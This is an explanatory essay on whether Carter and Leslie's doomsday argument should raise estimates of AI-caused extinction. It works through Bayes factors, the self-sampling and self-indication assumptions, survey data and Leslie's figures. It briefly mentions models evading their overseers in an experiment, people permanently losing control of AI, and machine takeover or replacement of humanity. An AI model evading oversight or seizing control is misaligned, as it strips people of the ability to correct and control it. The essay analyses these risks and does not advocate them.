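# Whether the doomsday argument should raise estimates of near-term extinction from AI

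## Two ways to estimate the chance of extinction

The doomsday argument uses probability to estimate how long humanity will last. The physicist Brandon Carter devised it, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print, in 1989. It starts from a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births, which is roughly 118 billionth for someone born now. People alive today would be extraordinarily early in human history if humanity survives for millions of years and settles the galaxy, but their place would be fairly ordinary if it dies out soon. Carter and Leslie concluded that people should assign early extinction a higher probability than they would from the evidence about wars, asteroids and epidemics alone.

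Researchers and forecasters who estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity normally reason from what AI systems can do, how they behave and who controls them, not from birth rank. Someone who already has such an estimate and then comes across the doomsday argument has to decide whether to raise that estimate.

### Estimates from evidence about AI

A hazard-based estimate derives the probability of extinction from evidence about particular dangers. One method is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 50% chance that developers will build AI systems able to outperform people at almost every task before 2100. Given such systems, she gives a 20% chance that people permanently lose control of them and, given that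 loss, a 30% chance that everyone dies. Her estimate for this route to extinction is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. An experiment in which models evaded their overseers would be a reason to raise the second figure but not the first. Other routes, such as a pathogen that someone designs with AI help, would need separate estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides some of the probabilities needed to estimate the risk step by step. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and 10% if it progresses so fast that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A reader who considered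 those two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would arrive at 6%.

The 6% figure is still for mass death, not extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put 12% on an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century and 3% on an AI-caused extinction. Applying the same ratio would reduce 6% to 1.5%. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different panels and years, but it gives some idea of how much lower an estimate can be for extinction than for mass death.

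Many published figures come from a simpler procedure, asking experts for the final probability directly. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers this way four times since 2016, according to its methodology *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which collected answers in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the previous round's English question, which asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in the latest round was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

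Only about one in ten invitees replied. The survey's organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at those venues, are probably under-represented, and they warn that even expert opinion may be inaccurate about a risk without precedent. A survey median also describes only the opinion of the group asked, and groups can differ a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question before the event began, and their median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an evening about AI risk, and the wording and answer format differed somewhat from the survey's, so the gap does not show that either group is wrong.

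The question's wording also combines extinction with an outcome that humanity could survive, and the two need to be separated here. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of a tenth of the world's population from which humanity can recover. It defines an existential catastrophe as one that either eliminates humanity or permanently cuts off what it could have become. Examples of the second kind include a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove and the permanent disempowerment of people who go on living. P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, often covers both kinds. Combining them does little harm in most discussions, but it is a serious problem for the doomsday argument because birth rank bears only on how many people will ever live. If humanity spent the next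 million years under the rule of machines, there might still be trillions of births.

Estimates of extinction alone are scarcer, and several recent ones are single remarks. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, according to SMARTmania's summary, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and safety team members are over-represented among them.

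Forecasters on the website Metaculus give much lower estimates. In March 2026, their mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to the revised version of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). One could defend 3% or 10% as a starting figure, and some respected people give estimates well outside that range.

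### An estimate from birth rank

The doomsday argument uses none of this material. The chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 2002) introduces its logic with an example of two urns that look alike. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin decides which urn a man draws from, and he draws ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so he should be about 99.999% sure that he drew from the small urn.

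The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to people instead of balls. Suppose only two totals are possible for the number of humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 20 trillion, and ordinary evidence leaves them equally likely. (The smaller total has to exceed the roughly 118 billion births so far, or our birth rank would rule it out.) If each person's birth rank is like a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be, the chance of having ours is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 20 trillion on the larger. The first chance is a hundred times the second, so odds of 1 to 1 become 100 to 1 for the smaller total, a probability of about 99%.

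In the example, the even starting odds are the prior, meaning the probabilities before one takes birth rank into account. The odds of 100 to 1 are the posterior, the probabilities afterwards. The Bayes factor is the amount by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another, here 100. The reference class is the set from which one treats oneself as a random draw, here every human who ever lives. The procedure, called the birth-rank update, is the same with more than two hypotheses. One multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by 1/N, where N is the total number of humans on that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

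The exact birth rank hardly matters to the arithmetic. Bostrom and other writers of his time assumed 60 billion births so far, but using 118 billion changes nothing as long as both possible totals of human births are larger than that. The update depends on the ratio between the two totals, so the larger the future humanity might have had, the more the update lowers its probability. Bostrom's example compares 200 billion with 200 trillion, a ratio of a thousand, which raises a prior of only 5% for the smaller total to about 98%. The physicist Ken Olum uses the same totals in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) and observes that the short future becomes nearly certain unless its prior probability was about one in a thousand or less.

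### The assumptions behind the update

Applying the urn reasoning to people requires a further principle, because nobody actually drew a human life at random. Bostrom calls this principle the self-sampling assumption (SSA): each observer should reason as if they were a random draw from all the actual observers in their reference class. The doomsday calculation also requires that class to consist of all past, present and future humans.

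Both assumptions are open to question, and the choice of reference class can change the result. If a woman treats herself as a random draw from everyone born on or after the day she was born, she is among the first members of her class. The longer humanity lasts, the more unusual that position becomes, so she would have to expect extinction almost immediately. Bostrom takes this as a sign that a class can be too narrow, and he adds a case that is harder to dismiss. Someone gives a 25% chance to humanity dying out before 2100, and expects knowledge that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA to last exactly as long as humanity does. She can update her estimate using either all humans as her class or only those who know about Crick and Watson. The two classes give different posterior probabilities for what she regards as the same event.

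In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal argues that the doomsday argument's dependence on an arbitrary choice of reference class discredits it. He rejects Bostrom's reply that choosing a class resembles choosing a prior. Evidence can correct a prior, which expresses a belief about the world, but no observation could show that a reference class was mistaken. The size of any adjustment to an estimate of AI risk would therefore depend on a choice that no discovery about AI could settle.

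A deeper difficulty is that SSA takes one's existence for granted. Olum illustrates this with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On doomsday-style reasoning, you should have thought heads and tails equally likely before you saw your room number. A low number was certain on heads and had a chance of only 1 in 100 on tails, so you should now be about 99% confident of heads. Olum objects that tails would have made a hundred times as many people, so the fact that you exist should already have led you to favour tails by 100 to 1. The low room number favours heads by the same factor, so you end at even odds.

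He relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers in proportion to their number. Applied to the human future, SIA favours any hypothesis H in proportion to N, the number of humans who ever live if H is true.

P(H | one exists) ∝ P(H) × N  (SIA)

P(one's rank | H, one exists) = 1/N  (SSA)

P(H | one's rank) ∝ P(H) × N × 1/N = P(H)

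The two factors cancel for every N, so the posterior equals the prior. In the example with totals of 200 billion and 20 trillion, existence shifts the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favor of the larger total, and birth rank shifts them back to even. Someone who accepts both SIA and SSA and starts with a 3% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI therefore keeps that estimate. Neal shows that the choice of reference class also stops mattering under both assumptions, as long as the class includes everyone who could have observed what you have observed, because its size drops out of the formula.

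Whether to accept SIA depends on whether one's own existence is more like being picked at random or being guaranteed a place. Olum describes a laboratory version of each. In the first, an experimenter flips a coin and picks subjects at random from a large pool, ten on heads and a thousand on tails. Everyone agrees that being picked is then evidence for tails. In the second, she has promised to include you however the coin lands, so your presence is not evidence either way, and a low room number favours heads. The doomsday argument works only if the world resembles the second case. Olum thinks it resembles the first, because everyone in the rooms should be able to reason alike, and at most ten people can be guaranteed a place if the coin might land heads. Anyone who claims the guarantee is therefore claiming that they had to exist while most of the others did not have to.

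However, SIA has its own awkward consequence, known as the presumptuous philosopher problem. Suppose ordinary evidence equally supports two cosmological theories, one implying that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA would favour the first by a trillion to one without further evidence, and would still favour it after almost any experiment that seemed to refute it. Bostrom regards this as proof that SIA is wrong. Neal argues that no clear conclusion follows when the theories differ in the size of the universe, and he proposes replacing both SSA and SIA with conditioning on the fact that someone exists with all of one's memories. This method gives the same answers as SSA and SIA together wherever it is clear how to apply them, so it also leaves the chance of extinction unchanged.

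The case for raising an AI estimate therefore depends on accepting SSA with a reference class limited roughly to humans, and on rejecting SIA and any other rule that has the same effect. Bostrom rejects SIA but still expects the doomsday argument to fail.

### Carter and Leslie's version against Gott's

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published another argument that often goes by the same name but needs no prior. Gott reasoned that if there is nothing special about the moment at which one observes something, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of the thing's lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that the time remaining is between 1/39 of the time elapsed and 39 times the time elapsed. Gott had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was about eight years old, and it fell in 1989, well within the interval. If the human species is 200,000 years old, the formula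 gives a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Bostrom's main objection is that Gott ignores everything one knows besides a thing's age. Somebody who belongs to a gang with explosives in the truck and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not forecast Stonehenge's future from its age. A forecast for humanity that leaves out AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics has the same defect. The result also depends on whether one counts years or births. Gott's formula gives x/(t + x) as the chance that something of age t will end within a further period x. For humanity over the next hundred years, that is about 0.05%. Counting births instead, with 118 billion so far and an assumed 12 billion in the coming century, gives about 9%. Replacing a hazard-based estimate with Gott's rule could as easily lower a worried researcher's figure as raise it.

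Carter and Leslie's version works differently, and it is the one that "doomsday argument" means from here on. It begins with a prior informed by evidence about actual dangers and changes that prior by a factor. As Bostrom reports, Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities: a person who was extremely confident of a long future might remain fairly confident afterwards. A hazard-based estimate of extinction from AI can therefore enter the calculation as the prior, with the following result. Let p be that estimate, and let k be the Bayes factor that birth rank supplies, which is the average of 1/N if AI causes extinction divided by the average of 1/N if it does not. The adjusted probability is

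p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

A hazard-based estimate gives a probability p of extinction from AI, and the doomsday argument multiplies the odds of extinction by a factor k. If k is 100, a probability of 3% rises to about 76%, and one of 10% rises to about 92%. If the self-indication assumption (SIA) holds, k is effectively 1 and the probability stays at p. The question is whether one should report p or something higher.

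## How John Leslie applied the argument to concrete dangers

In 1996 John Leslie used ordinary evidence about war, disease, technology and the environment to estimate a risk of about 5% that humanity would die out within five centuries. He then applied the doomsday argument and raised the estimate to 40%. His estimate covers extinction from all causes, of which AI is one, but a forecaster who wanted to adjust an estimate of AI risk would have to follow the same steps.

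The chapters of Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) follow those steps. Two chapters cover the dangers, a third covers his judgment of how large the risks are, and the doomsday argument comes only in the fifth. A month before the book came out, he published a short version for general readers in a magazine article, *The end is nigh* (Leslie 1996), which includes both the 5% and the 40% figures.

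### The dangers behind the 5%

Most of Leslie's article surveys ways in which everyone might die. The Soviet Union's nuclear bombs remained after its collapse, and Leslie thought the danger of accidental nuclear war might be higher than ever. An aggressor could engineer a new disease and spread it as an aerosol, relying on a vaccine that then failed. Gases that attack the ozone layer alarmed him more than radioactive pollution did, because plankton in the oceans can't be protected from the added ultraviolet light. Warming might release methane from the land and the continental shelves, which would cause more warming. As a precedent for natural disease, he cited myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia.

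Leslie also considered dangers that most people had never heard of. One was that a particle accelerator might produce a lump of quark matter that turns everything it touches into more of itself. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays would have set off such a disaster long ago if it were possible. Leslie answered that cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, which could decay before they met enough ordinary matter to grow. He often looked for gaps in reassurances like this and assigned a small probability to disasters that other people would have considered impossible.

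The book's list is longer, with seven well-recognised risks and sixteen that people often overlook, from supernovas to an unwillingness to rear children. "Something-we-know-not-what" appears twice. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced the list in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996).

Leslie does not show in the article how these dangers add up to 5%. He calls the figure a "guesstimate", though not an arbitrary one. It is based on hazards, but it resembles AI researchers' survey answers more than a calculation that multiplies probabilities. It is also low compared with present-day forecasts. If the risk is the same every year, 5% over five centuries comes to about 1% per century. A forecaster who gives 3% to extinction from AI alone by 2100 already starts well above Leslie's estimate for all dangers together.

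### What Leslie said about computers

Leslie expected it to take another two or three centuries before nanotechnology's tiny self-copying machines could smother the planet. He wrote that full-sized computers were the main threat in the near future. They control nuclear weapons to a degree unknown to the public, and they run information systems whose breakdown might be catastrophic. He also noted that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century.

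A fault in a missile-warning system does not require an intelligent machine, so the prospect of computers overtaking humans is closer to what people now mean by extinction risk from AI. But Leslie was mainly concerned with humans who would welcome it. He reported that several AI researchers had suggested it might be good if computers replaced all humans, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this. Leslie added that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves". He did not explain why they would, and he wrote nothing more in the article about how people might lose control of such systems. Many current estimates of the risk depend on such a loss of control.

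Leslie objected to computers replacing humanity because he thought it far from clear that they would ever be truly conscious, however smart they were, and without consciousness they could not have lives worth living. He also criticized philosophers who teach that merely possible people cannot have a right to be born. He counted such doctrines as another threat to survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers", because they make extinction look like no great loss.

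Whether machines can be conscious also affects the birth-rank calculation. In *The Long View*, a review of the book, Reilly (1998) describes the long future as one in which humans, or conscious entities they have devised, colonise space over millions of years. If conscious machines count as successors in this way, a future in which they replace us is one of the long futures that the update makes less probable. Replacement by machines that are not conscious would be extinction in the full sense.

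The summary of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) again lists "computers replacing humans entirely" among the dangers. But the 1996 article does not say how much of the 5% comes from AI, so Leslie left no AI estimate to adjust. An AI forecaster can borrow only his method and, perhaps, the size of his adjustment.

### How large the shift was

A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Leslie's two figures therefore imply a Bayes factor of about 12.7, the ratio of the second odds to the first.

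Leslie's book contains far larger shifts. Northcott reports in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* (2016) that Leslie calculates in the book that the argument could raise the probability of early extinction from 1% to 50%, or even to 99%. The first change requires a Bayes factor of 99, and the second requires one of about 9,800. Reilly recounts a lottery example from the book, much like Bostrom's urns, in which a Bayes factor of 100 raises a probability from 2% to 67%.

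The numbers in Leslie's article would also justify much more than 40%. If humanity dies out soon, he says, about one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive with us. That share falls to perhaps one in 10,000 if humanity lasts for many more centuries, and to fewer than one in ten million if it fills the galaxy. Even the one-in-10,000 figure gives a Bayes factor of 1,000, which would raise his 5% estimate to about 98%. He gives no calculation for the 40%, and says only that he found himself changing the figure after considering the dangers in the light of the argument.

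Leslie held that the argument is weaker if indeterminism is true, meaning that the future is not yet physically settled. The 1999 summary refers to people who accept the argument "in a weakened form" for this reason.

Another possible explanation is that humanity could survive the next five centuries and still never fill the galaxy. Suppose extinction within that period would leave a total of 150 billion births. If humanity survives it, suppose there is a one in ten chance that it dies out shortly afterwards, with a total of 200 billion births, and that it otherwise fills the galaxy. Our birth rank would be so improbable in a galactic future that the one in ten chance of a smaller future contributes nearly all of the average of 1/N, where N is the total number of births. The Bayes factor is then about 13, which raises a 5% probability of extinction within five centuries to 41%. Nothing in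 the article shows that Leslie reasoned this way, but the example shows that his figure need not be a mistake. Comparing only two totals exaggerates the shift if there is a real chance of a total in between.

Leslie may also have discounted the argument because it might be unsound. Someone who would put the risk of extinction at 98% if the argument is sound, and at 5% if it is not, would arrive at about 40% by giving the argument a 38% chance of being sound. In that case, the 40% would mostly reflect how much Leslie trusted the argument, and a reader who trusted it less would have no reason to adopt his estimate.

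The book gives a different final figure. Bracewell quotes Leslie as feeling inclined to say that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries is "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That leaves a risk of 30% or more. Bostrom (2009) also gives Leslie's figure as 30% and says it rests partly on the doomsday argument. The two figures do not strictly conflict, since "as high as" allows for a lower chance of survival and the article's wording is "little more than a half chance". But Leslie published them within weeks of each other. If the 30% also started from 5%, the implied Bayes factor is about 8, compared with nearly 13 for the article.

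The table applies each of these factors to the 3% estimate of extinction from AI used earlier.

| Shift in the probability of extinction | Implied Bayes factor | What a 3% estimate would become |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 30% (the book's figure, if it started from 5%) | 8.1 | 20% |
| 5% to 40% (the article) | 12.7 | 28% |
| 1% to 50% (the book's illustration) | 99 | 75% |
| 1% to 99% (the book's illustration) | 9,801 | 99.7% |

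These figures illustrate scale and are not forecasts. Leslie's shift concerned extinction from any cause within five centuries. The right factor for extinction from AI by 2100 would depend on what else might happen to humanity, including extinction by other means. But even the smallest factor in the table multiplies the 3% estimate by more than six, and Leslie's writings do not determine which row to use.

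### Magnified dangers and the charge of fatalism

Leslie wrote that the argument "greatly magnified" the threats he had already described, but he did not present birth rank as a danger in itself. Reilly likewise calls the argument more a way to recalculate known risks than a proof of early extinction.

The update formula multiplies the probabilities of several dangers by the same amount if each would end humanity at about the same total number of births. In Leslie's case the whole risk grew from 5% to 40%, so each danger in it became eight times as probable. If AI had accounted for one percentage point of the original 5, it would have accounted for eight of the 40. A danger with a probability of zero would have stayed at zero. The doomsday argument therefore can't persuade someone who sees no way for AI to kill everyone, and that person would still need the kind of evidence that persuades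 AI researchers. Leslie's survey of dangers is essential to his argument because it supports the initial probabilities that the update multiplies.

Treaties, vaccines and safety research can still make a difference under Leslie's argument, although it can sound fatalistic to say that our early place in the birth order points towards extinction. Leslie estimates the dangers first and then applies the argument to the result, so whatever reduces the dangers also reduces the final figure. Suppose arms control and safety research had cut his starting risk from 5% to 2.5%. With the same Bayes factor of 12.7, the adjusted risk would have been about 25% instead of 40%. The reduction is 2.5 percentage points before the adjustment and more than 15 after it, so a person who accepts the adjustment has more reason to support such work.

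Reilly writes of Leslie's book that dangers that seem very speculative to someone nearly certain of a long future become more menacing once a short future has a substantial probability, and that we might do well to react to some of them more vigorously. He adds that Leslie does not think early extinction is inevitable and has high hopes for a galactic future. The 1999 summary likewise ends by saying that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

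The charge is still partly right, however. The programme in the example halves the starting risk but cuts the adjusted risk by only about two fifths. The update favours every hypothesis on which few humans will live, including those on which the programme fails. Accepting the argument should therefore make people somewhat less confident that their precautions will work, even as it gives them more reason to take precautions. This effect is severe when the Bayes factor is in the thousands. Halving a starting risk of 1% would then lower an adjusted risk of 99% only to 98%.

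### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers accepted the dangers but doubted the argument. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Doom soon?* (1997), sympathised with the book's main thrust but did not find the doomsday argument convincing. John Allemang, in Quill and Quire's *The End of the World* (1996), thought that Leslie gave the argument disproportionate space and found the survey of risks the most accessible part. Their position is consistent because Leslie formed his 5% estimate before he considered birth rank. A reader who rejects the update can keep that estimate, just as an AI forecaster who rejects it can keep an estimate of 3%.

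Northcott notes that several reviewers, whom he does not name, raised a more basic complaint by asking how an abstract argument about probability could influence concrete causal processes. The order of births does not make a virus more contagious or an AI system harder to control, and the doomsday argument would be absurd if it implied otherwise.

The best reply is that the argument concerns what people should believe about the dangers and does not change the dangers themselves. Bostrom draws this distinction in replying to the philosopher Mark Greenberg, who reviewed Leslie's book in the London Review of Books in 1999. Greenberg pointed out that a proportion in a population may not match any individual's chances. A higher proportion of Floridians than of Georgians may die each year, even if any given person would be safer in Florida. Likewise, the share of humans who are born early need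 not be anyone's chance of being born early. Bostrom (2001), in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, agrees about the statistics but calls the point irrelevant. He doubts that a person has any physical chance of having one birth rank rather than another. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is only a rule for how confident a person should be of having a given birth rank, supposing a particular total number of humans.

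Bostrom defends such confidence by imagining a man with amnesia who has forgotten his birth rank. A reliable informant tells him that there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total. He has no evidence about which human he is, so he should consider every rank equally likely under each total. If he then learns that he is about the 60 billionth, he should become much more confident of the smaller total. Bostrom argues that someone who never forgot his rank should hold the same view, because he ends up with the same information.

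This answers the complaint that the argument needs a mysterious causal influence, but not Greenberg's last objection, about why the man should take his existence for granted. Greenberg writes that the inference works only if you know that you would have existed even if humanity had died out early. Bostrom replies that this objection relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), which he rejects. He adds that people can be ignorant of their birth rank but hardly of whether they exist, so the amnesia story supports SSA without supporting SIA. That is a reason not to derive SIA from the amnesia case, but it does not show that SIA is false. If SIA is true, Leslie should have stayed at 5%.

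Reilly thought the chief objection was perhaps that a Roman could have used the same argument to predict early extinction, and would have been wrong. In Reilly's account, Leslie replied that the Roman would have been right to think that living so early was unlikely if humanity had a long future, but that he did in fact live early. Any rule that tells people to expect to be ordinary will mislead the few who are not. In the article, Leslie imagines 100,000 civilisations of about equal size, whose members all believe that they belong to the first. Only about one in 100,000 of them would be right, so each would do better to assume the opposite, even though the members of the first civilisation would then be mistaken. The Roman's error is therefore weak evidence against the method, but it shows that people can follow the method correctly and still be wrong about their own time. No one alive now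 can check whether we are in the Roman's position.

Bracewell criticized Leslie's numbers, writing that after so much discussion of risk assessment, Leslie merely tells the reader what he feels inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically because the total cannot exceed 100%. Bracewell answered that anyone facing several risks of death can calculate a combined probability for each year, as actuaries do. He was right that the 100% limit doesn't prevent this. For example, two independent risks of 60% and 50% combine to 80%, because the chance of escaping both is 20%.

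Actuaries, though, work from records of many deaths, and there are no records of human extinctions. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, since a nuclear war could cause famine and disease. A more elaborate calculation would still have rested on Leslie's guesses. Reilly argues that the case for inflating the risks stands even though nobody can quantify them. This is a fair defence of the 5%, because a reader can replace it with a better figure and apply the same Bayes factor. It is a weaker defence of the 40%, which also depends on how many people would live if humanity survived and on how far one trusts the argument. Better evidence about nuclear weapons or AI systems can improve the first estimate, but Leslie also guessed the size of the shift from 5% to 40%, which actuarial methods could not have supplied.

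## Which AI futures the update favours

The Bayes factor for extinction from AI depends on what would happen to humanity if AI did not destroy it. To apply the birth-rank update, a forecaster therefore has to list the futures in which people survive AI, guess the total number of births (N) in each, and divide her probability of survival among them. Evidence about AI systems will not help her much with these guesses, but they can affect the result more than her original estimate of the extinction risk does.

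### One estimate with several alternatives

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI kills everyone around 2050. About 118 billion people have been born so far, and at the present rate about 3 billion more would be born by then, for a total of 121 billion. All the inputs in this example are illustrative.

The size of the update depends on which alternative to extinction from AI the forecaster considers, even if her evidence about AI stays the same. If the only alternative is that birth rates keep falling and humanity dies out after 30 billion further births, 148 billion people will have been born in total. Our birth rank is then only about 1.2 times as probable if AI kills everyone as it is if the population declines, and her 5% probability of extinction from AI rises to about 6%. If the only alternative is expansion into space, with 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) in total, the Bayes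 factor is about 83,000 and the 5% rises to 99.98%.

A more careful forecaster would allow for several alternatives. Suppose she gives 45% to humanity lasting another ten thousand years on Earth, with 100 million births a year, and 50% to expansion into space. The table shows the update.

| Future | Total births (N) | Prior | Prior ÷ N, with N in billions | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone around 2050 | 121 billion | 5% | 0.000413 | 51% |
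| Ten thousand more years on Earth | 1.118 trillion | 45% | 0.000403 | 49% |
| Expansion into space | 10¹⁶ | 50% | 0.00000005 | 0.006% |

The Bayes factor is now about 20. Expansion is the most likely future before the update and has almost no probability after it, so the result depends almost entirely on how the forecaster weighs extinction against the ten thousand years on Earth. If she had given 10% to those ten thousand years and 85% to expansion, her 5% for extinction would have risen to 82%. If she had kept 50% for expansion but moved ten percentage points from the ten thousand years to population decline, it would have risen to only 29%. Two people who agree about everything AI might do can therefore reach very different estimates of extinction risk because they disagree about birth rates.

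AI may also affect which of the other futures comes about. Suppose humanity can spread through space only with the help of advanced AI, and stays on Earth for ten thousand years only if nobody builds it. Before the update, the forecaster gives a 55% chance that someone builds advanced AI and, if so, a 9% chance that it kills everyone. After the update, the chance that someone builds it is still about 51%, but the chance that it then kills everyone is 99.99%, even though the only new evidence is a count of births. The second figure rises so much because, on these assumptions, advanced AI that doesn't kill everyone leads to an enormous population, and the update strongly favours futures with fewer people.

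### Other futures with few births

The update raises the probability of any future in which few people are ever born, whatever the cause. Suppose the forecaster also gives 1% to an engineered pandemic that kills everyone around 2050, and takes that percentage point from the scenario of ten thousand years on Earth. The update raises AI extinction to 46% and pandemic extinction to 9%, so AI extinction remains five times as likely as pandemic extinction. The physicist Raphael Bousso reaches the same conclusion in *It Is Easy To Predict The Future* (2015), from the assumption that we are probably typical among intelligent beings. He infers that humanity will probably die out within a million years, but that this is no evidence about whether AI will be responsible.

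Birth rank provides little evidence about when an AI disaster might happen. If humans went extinct in 2030, the total number ever born would be about 2% smaller than if they went extinct in 2050, so the update favours the earlier date by a factor of only 1.02. Even extinction in 2150 would bring the total to just 134 billion or so, and the update would favour 2050 over 2150 by a factor of about 1.1. Judging whether dangerous AI is four or 24 years away therefore requires evidence about AI.

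Some very good futures also contain few births. Suppose AI leads to medicine that stops ageing, and people almost stop having children, so that the eight billion or so people alive in 2050 live for a million years. The total number of people ever born would stay close to 121 billion, just as it would if AI had killed them all. If the forecaster moves five percentage points to this future from the one in which humanity lasts ten thousand years on Earth, the update leaves extinction from AI and very long life at about 35% each. *The Doomsday Argument* also notes that humanity could survive for millions of years with few births if people lived much longer.

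The cosmologist Fergus Simpson, in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), calls this the one remaining optimistic interpretation of the doomsday argument. He adds that it fails if one should reason as a random draw from observer-moments (short stretches of experienced time) instead of from people. A million years of life for eight billion people would contain far more observer-moments than all of human history so far, so the update would greatly lower the probability of that future.

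Permanent disempowerment differs from extinction because it is a catastrophe after which many people could still be born. Suppose that 5 of the 45 percentage points assigned to humanity lasting ten thousand years on Earth go to a future in which machines rule and humans can never regain control. The update raises the probability of this future only from 5% to about 5.5%, while it raises the probability of extinction from 5% to 51%. If the machines ruled for a million years instead, with 100 million human births a year, the probability of disempowerment would fall below 0.1%. Birth rank also gives no reason to expect subjection rather than freedom if both would last equally long and include the same number of people.

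P(doom) figures are therefore awkward to update. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. One version was limited to the next hundred years, and another asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI systems, but all three combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment. Suppose a respondent answers 10%, thinks that any disempowered humanity would last ten thousand years on Earth, and gives 40% to ten thousand years of freedom and 50% to expansion. Her answer doesn't show how much of the 10% is extinction. The update raises it to 70% if all of it is, 56% if half is and 31% if only a tenth is.

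### Whether AI successors count as observers

The calculations so far count only humans, but a takeover might leave behind an enormous population of machines. If those machines belong to our reference class, they add to N. Bousso concludes that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of thinking machines is extremely unlikely to replace us, because that would make us among the very first intelligent observers on Earth.

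Suppose the forecaster in the example divides her 5% equally between two kinds of AI extinction. In one, the machines disappear too or never become observers. In the other, 10¹⁶ machine minds succeed us, and all of them count as observers. The update lowers the probability of extinction with successors from 2.5% to about 0.0004% and raises the probability of extinction without them from 2.5% to about 34%. The total risk of extinction from AI is then about 34% instead of 51%.

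If she were certain that any AI takeover would leave 10¹⁶ successors who count, the update would lower her estimate of extinction from 5% to about 0.001%. But with the other inputs unchanged, the update raises her estimate unless she thinks that about 95% or more of AI extinctions would leave such a population. A forecaster who sees even a 20% chance that the machines left after a takeover would not be observers, or would soon break down, would still have to raise her estimate considerably.

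Leslie doubted that computers would ever be truly conscious. If only conscious beings count, this doubt makes the doomsday argument more alarming about AI, because it removes a reason to exempt machine takeover from the update. It also matters for expansion into space. If unconscious machines filled the galaxy while a modest human population stayed at home, the machines would add nothing to N, so their numbers would not make that future less probable under the update.

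If the forecaster starts with even odds that the 10¹⁶ machines that follow a takeover would be conscious, then, given that such a takeover happens, the update moves the odds to about 83,000 to 1 against. It is hard to believe that we could learn so much about a computer's mind from the number of human births so far. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the method, or at least to doubt that conscious machines belong in the same reference class as humans.

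Consciousness may not be the right criterion for membership in the reference class. Bousso counts intelligent objects, human or artificial, and says only that the class should be defined by general criteria that we meet and that aren't carefully constructed to make us special. On his criterion, the update counts against a takeover by a vast population of intelligent machines even if none of them is conscious. If the class includes only humans, the update raises the probability of extinction by such machines to the full 51%, whether or not they are conscious.

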